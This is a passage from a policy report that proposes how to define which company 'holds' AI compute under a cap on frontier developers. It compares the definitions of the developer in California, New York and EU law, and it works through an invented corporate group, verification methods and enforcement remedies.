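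Suppliers that use the exemption must file monthly reports on their shipments, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other users, and the quantity and TPP of the chips. Over time, these reports could give BIS a partial register of who owns advanced chips in the five countries. The reports would show less about who rents the chips, because a new tenant can start using them without a new shipment.

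BIS also plans to put pressure on governments that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from their countries or require licences for more of their chip purchases. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A local authority that can visit a data centre and demand its records is better placed than BIS to find out who uses the chips, though it may be reluctant to drive away a profitable industry.

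## Defining the holder for a cap on AI developers

US export rules restrict a customer according to where its parent company is headquartered, which a supplier can usually look up. A cap on developers would be harder to apply, because the regulator would have to work out how much compute each developer can use, including what it gets through investors, partners and contractors. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already define who is responsible for a powerful AI model. None of them caps compute, but their definitions are a natural starting point.

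### How AI laws identify the developer

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer has extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. The law's list of definitions does not define control or set a percentage for it.

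Affiliates count toward the revenue test but not toward the compute threshold. If three subsidiaries of one parent each train a separate model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the group has used 2.7 × 10²⁶, but none of the three is a frontier developer. That makes sense for a law about the risks of individual models, but a per-holder cap would have to add up the compute used by all three.

The law is less clear about two affiliates that train the same model. The law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so if one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and its affiliate fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and neither company has reached the threshold alone.

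New York's RAISE Act deals with this better. The bill that rewrote the act, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines an affiliate the same way but counts a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert" as a "person", so two companies that trained a model together could count as one developer. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

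An earlier version of the act came closer to measuring a company's total compute. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue. Spending would be a poor basis for a cap because prices vary. If an H100 running at 40% of capacity costs $2 an hour, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. At $1 an hour, it pays for twice as many. A developer whose shareholder rents it chips at a discount could therefore use more compute than its rivals before reaching the limit.

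Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a model's provider as whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. This covers a company that commissions a model from an outside laboratory. But the article doesn't define an affiliate, and it leaves out models that a company uses only for research before release. Under a cap, leaving out research models would be a very large gap, because developers use so much of their compute for research. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added definitions of small and medium-sized companies, but these help determine who gets simpler paperwork, not whose compute to add together.

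The European Commission's *General FAQ* also explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider under EU rules only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, another company can add almost 2 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider. This spares small firms that adapt a model for their own customers from a provider's obligations, but a cap should count those operations toward some holder's total.

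### A proposed definition

The following definition is this report's own proposal; it is not existing law and does not appear in any of the works cited. It assumes that the cap is meant to stop any one developer from getting so far ahead that rivals and governments cannot check it.

1. **Quantity:** A holder's total is the AI computing power it can use for its own work on any given day, measured in H100 equivalents, whether it owns or rents the chips.
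2. **Ownership:** The total includes the compute of any company in which the holder has more than half of the shares or votes. A stake of 20% to 50% creates a presumption of control.
3. **Control:** The total also includes the compute of any company the holder controls. Having one of five listed powers creates a presumption of control, which the holder can rebut.
4. **Contracts:** Compute that someone else uses to develop a model for the holder counts toward the holder.
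5. **Joint projects:** If several holders train a model together, all the compute counts toward each holder that receives the model.
6. **Exemptions:** Lenders and investors with no say over what a developer trains do not have its compute counted toward them.
7. **Reporting:** Developers and data centres report every quarter, and their reports must match.
8. **Remedies:** A holder that reports an excess has 90 days to remove it. A holder that hides one loses part of its future allowance and the use of any model it trained with the excess.

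The 20% threshold and the 90-day period are judgment calls, and a legislature could reasonably choose different numbers. The other choices depend more on how developers get and use compute.

### Chips, reservations and operations

Counting only the chips a developer owns would miss most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use. Counting operations would measure most exactly what a developer has done, but the regulator might learn of an excess only after the training run had finished. The chips available to a developer show what it could do next month. The proposal therefore limits those chips and uses records of operations to check the reports.

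Reserved capacity counts toward the developer's total from the day the supplier delivers it, even if it sits idle, because the developer could start a training run on it immediately. The developer also reports contracts for later years, but these don't count toward its total because some of that capacity may never be delivered.

Chips that an owner rents out count toward the customer's total. Some owners can take their chips back, as SpaceX can with the capacity it rents to Anthropic. Before doing so, an owner would have to show that it would still be within the cap. A 90-day notice period gives the regulator time to check.

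The total covers chips used for training models and for serving users, because a developer can switch chips between the two. A developer at its limit could avoid turning customers away by licensing a finished model to an independent cloud company. The chips that served the model would then count toward the cloud company's total, as long as the developer could not use them for anything else.

### Ownership and control

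The proposal uses full attribution because whoever controls a company can use all of its compute for one training run. Proportional attribution would measure an investor's share of the profits instead.

Under Alaska's 10% threshold, Anthropic's compute could count in full toward both Google's and Amazon's totals. A 20% threshold avoids this double counting. If Microsoft still owns more than 20% of OpenAI, it would be presumed to control OpenAI, but it could present evidence that OpenAI makes its own decisions.

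An investor can also control a company with a much smaller stake, or none. Under the proposal, the regulator would presume control if a holder could do any of the following:

- choose or veto the models that the company trains
- direct the company's compute to different work
- appoint or remove its chief executive or head of research
- stop it from borrowing money or renting compute elsewhere
- get its trained models before other customers, or instead of them

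The fourth power resembles DISH's hold over the two companies it financed. The fifth matters because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy has most of what the compute produced. Ordinary shareholder protections, such as a veto over selling the whole company, would not count.

An investor that can veto a developer's new loans could probably rebut the presumption if the developer had enough cash for several years and three independent cloud suppliers, but not if the developer would soon run out of money.

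### Contracts and joint projects

Under the proposal, a laboratory works for a holder if the holder will receive the model's weights or have exclusive use of the model. A laboratory that sells access to the same model to anyone who pays is not working for any particular customer. This test is more definite than the word "for" in the US remote-access rule. If a laboratory uses 60% of its compute on a model for one holder, that 60% counts toward the holder's total.

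An option to buy a laboratory would not count toward the cap by itself, because the holder cannot use the laboratory's chips until it exercises the option. Before exercising it, the holder would have to check that the added chips would not put its total over the cap, just as an owner would before taking back chips it had rented out.

Joint projects need a stricter rule because two companies can use copies of the same model at once, but they can't do that with a chip. Five developers might each put 300,000 chips into one project. If the regulator divided the compute among them, each would count 300,000 chips toward a cap of one million, yet all five would receive a model that took 1.5 million chips to train. Counting the whole project toward each developer would put all five over the cap.

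This would also block some projects that a government may want, such as shared safety research on a very large model. The regulator should be able to license such projects individually, with conditions on who may use the result. European Commission guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of its model. This gives officials one organisation to deal with, but under a cap, the same rule would let the other members receive the model without using any of their own allowance.

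### One group under three definitions

The following invented group has five companies. The figures are in thousands of H100 equivalents, and the cap is 1,000.

| Company | Chips it owns | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 400 | Developer |
| Investor, which owns 27% of the developer | 2,000 | Investor 300, developer 350, unrelated customers 1,350 |
| Joint venture, half owned by the developer and half by a rival | 200 | Developer 150, rival 50, each for its own models |
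| Laboratory that the developer spun off | 250 | Laboratory, under an exclusive contract to build models for the developer |
| Rival | 850 | Rival |

The first definition, majority ownership, counts the chips that a company and its majority-owned subsidiaries own. The second counts all the chips of any company that the holder controls or has at least a 20% stake in, and attributes them up the chain of ownership. The third counts the chips that a company uses or that someone else uses for it.

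| Counted toward | Majority ownership | 20% ownership plus control | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 400 | 850 | **1,150** |
| Investor | **2,000** | **2,850** | 300 |
| Rival | 850 | **1,050** | 900 |
| Joint venture | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Laboratory | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Investor's other customers | 0 | 0 | 1,350 |
| Sum | 3,700 | 5,200 | 3,700 |

The figures in bold are over the cap. The five companies own 3.7 million chips between them. The second definition counts 1.5 million more than that because it includes the developer's own chips twice, the laboratory's three times and the joint venture's four times.

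Neither ownership definition counts the 350 thousand chips the developer rents, so neither puts it over the cap, even though it can use more compute than anyone else in the group. Both put the investor over the cap, although it uses only 300 thousand chips and rents out the rest. The second definition also puts the rival over the cap, because it adds all of the joint venture's chips to the rival's total when the rival can use only a quarter of them. If the joint venture's two owners were training one model together and both received it, the rival's total really would be 1,050 thousand.

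Counting use gives the right answer only because it includes work done under contract. If the laboratory counted as a separate user, the developer's total would drop to 900, and spinning off the laboratory would have brought the developer under the cap without changing what the developer could train.

The third column matches the proposal as long as the investor can rebut the presumption that comes with its 27% stake. If the investor could choose which models the developer trained, the developer's compute would also count toward the investor's total, bringing it to 1,450. The regulator would then count the same chips toward two companies, because both could decide how to use them.

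### Lenders, passive investors and universities

A cap that counts the chips a company uses already leaves out a company like Valor, which holds title to chips that SpaceX uses. A lender needs an exemption mainly for when a borrower defaults. A bank or investment fund should then be able to take back the chips and sell or rent them to someone within the cap. A lender that trains models itself should not get this exemption, for the same reason that Canada does not let a fish processor take over a borrower's licence.

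A passive investor with a stake of 20% or more in a developer could rebut the presumption much as an investor in US commodity markets can, by showing that it does not know the developer's plans in advance and has no influence over them. A cloud company that also owns shares in the developer will always know how much compute it supplies, so that knowledge alone should not count against it. Detailed knowledge of what the developer will train should count against it.

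The RAISE Act exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic research. A cap of a million chips would not need this exemption, because no university has close to that many. The exemption could also do harm by giving a developer a reason to train a model through a university project.

### Checking the totals

Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that these companies verify the identity of large customers and report the risky ones to the government, much as banks do. Under a cap, the bills would help check what developers report. If a developer reported 50,000 chips, it could use at most 108 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter, so bills for 150 million chip-hours would show that it actually had at least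 69,000 chips.

A chip registry would record the owner and location of each advanced chip from the factory onwards. The regulator could then compare the two sets of records for each data centre:

chips in the registry = chips the operator can use + chips rented to named customers

In the invented group, the investor has 2 million registered chips, uses 300,000 and rents out 1.7 million. If it reported using only 250,000 itself, 50,000 would be unaccounted for. It could hide them by naming a false customer, but that customer would have to file a matching report and explain how it was using the 50,000 chips.

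Among other gaps, these records miss companies that use their own data centres, because such companies don't bill themselves. Egan and Heim suggest extending the checks to in-house compute, but an inspector would still need access to the data centre's logs to find out whether the company had reported training as other work.

A cloud company also sees only its own part of a customer's compute. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommend that cloud companies share information about customers close to a reporting threshold. Competitors who exchange customer data may break antitrust law, so it would be safer for each company to report to the regulator, which could add up the figures. The reporting threshold should be low, perhaps 1% of the cap, so that a developer could not use a few contracts to build up a large unreported total.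 Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that if cloud companies cooperated, a regulator could probably detect large workloads that a developer had split to avoid a threshold.

Identity checks show who signed the contract, but not always who directs the work. A cloud company may know that a laboratory rents 250,000 chips without knowing that all its models go to one developer. The regulator would need the laboratory's contracts to find that out, so the proposal requires developers to disclose their contracts, loans, options and owners.

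New York's disclosure rules for large frontier developers are a good model for private companies. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years, and must file the list again every two years or after a material change. For a listed company, the threshold is 50%. An investor with 27% would no longer be listed once the developer sold shares to the public, as Anthropic is preparing to do. Securities filings would still show large holders of voting shares, but Amazon's shares in Anthropic have no votes. A cap should use 5% for both private and listed companies.

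Heim and Egan point out that control over physical chips ends with the first sale. A chip registry can extend that control only if later buyers must also register and inspectors sometimes check that the chips are at their recorded locations. It would still miss smuggled chips and those from manufacturers in countries that do not take part.

### What happens to a holder over the cap

A developer may exceed the cap by accident, for example when a supplier delivers early. Ninety days would be enough to end a rental or find another customer for the chips. If the cap is a share of the world's compute, a developer could also exceed it because other companies had shut down data centres, and fining the developer for that would be unfair.

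Deliberate breaches of a cap on AI developers need a different remedy from the one used in fisheries. A fishing company that gives up its excess quota stops catching the extra fish, but a developer that gives up its excess chips still has the model it trained on them. An order to reduce its compute would come too late if the developer only wanted the extra chips to train that model. The regulator should therefore be able to stop a developer from using or selling a model it trained during a concealed breach. This would work poorly if the developer had already published the weights, since nobody could recall the copies.

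The proposal would also reduce a developer's allowance after it exceeded the cap. A developer that secretly used 200,000 extra chips for six months could have to stay 200,000 below the cap for a year. Cloud companies can enforce this quickly, because they can cut off a customer's access at any time.

Fines would have to be much higher than in current AI law. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation of its main safety duties, and $1,000 a day for failing to file an ownership statement. Renting 200,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs about $864 million a quarter, and a $3 million fine would not deter a company willing to spend that much. The law should also expressly prohibit exceeding the cap, to avoid the problem that ended Denmark's case against Kjeldsen.

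### Objections to the definition

#### Common suppliers could make rivals look affiliated

Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and supplies both with compute. If a common shareholder were enough to link two companies, a regulator might treat these rivals as one holder with about 2.9 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The proposal adds a company's compute only to the total of someone who controls it, so two developers with the same minority shareholder keep separate totals.

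The list of powers also has to leave out a supplier's ordinary right to end a rental, or almost every cloud company would seem to control its customers. This exclusion leaves a real form of influence uncounted, since a supplier short of chips can decide which developer gets them first. A competition authority would be better placed to deal with that influence than the agency that enforces the cap.

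#### An open-ended test could discourage investment

Investors might avoid a developer if they could not tell in advance whether they would count as controlling it. Under the proposal, anyone with less than 20% and none of the listed powers would clearly not count. Others could ask for a ruling before they invest, and the regulator should have to answer within a fixed time.

The rule would still make some investments less attractive. A cloud company close to its own cap would probably keep its stake in any developer below 20% and give up powers it would normally want. The rule is partly meant to have this effect, but it would also affect investors who never intended to direct a developer's research, and no definition can avoid that entirely.

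#### Compute could move abroad

Heim and Egan warn that if the United States alone regulated cloud computing, customers might go to countries with weaker rules, and cloud companies might move their business to foreign entities. The proposed cap counts a holder's chips wherever they are, so a Californian developer could not avoid it by renting chips in Norway, but could by moving the whole company to a country without a cap.

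The United States could make that harder by requiring American cloud companies to apply the cap to foreign customers. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the developer would have fewer places to go. But this would not stop a developer that could get enough Chinese chips. A cap by one country would hold back the developers under its authority and might let others overtake them. This objection is largely correct, and a better definition of the holder does not answer it.

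#### A cap could entrench incumbents

A cap could hurt smaller developers even though it restricts the largest ones first. The largest developers would keep the models they had trained before the cap took effect, and matching those models might take a newcomer more compute than the cap allowed. Better algorithms would reduce this advantage over time, but the proposal does not remove it.

Newcomers also depend on large investors. If a cloud company uses 900,000 chips for its own models and controls a start-up that uses 200,000, their combined 1.1 million puts the cloud company over the cap. It would have to give up control or cut its own use, so it might decide not to invest. The start-up could still raise money from funds that train no models, or sell the cloud company a smaller stake, though perhaps on worse terms.

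The regulator should not permanently exempt existing holdings, as New England did for fishing permits, because newcomers would then face a limit that their largest rivals did not. It should also excuse developers that use less than 1% of the cap from quarterly reports, since a company with 5,000 chips does not threaten the balance between developers and may not have a lawyer on staff.
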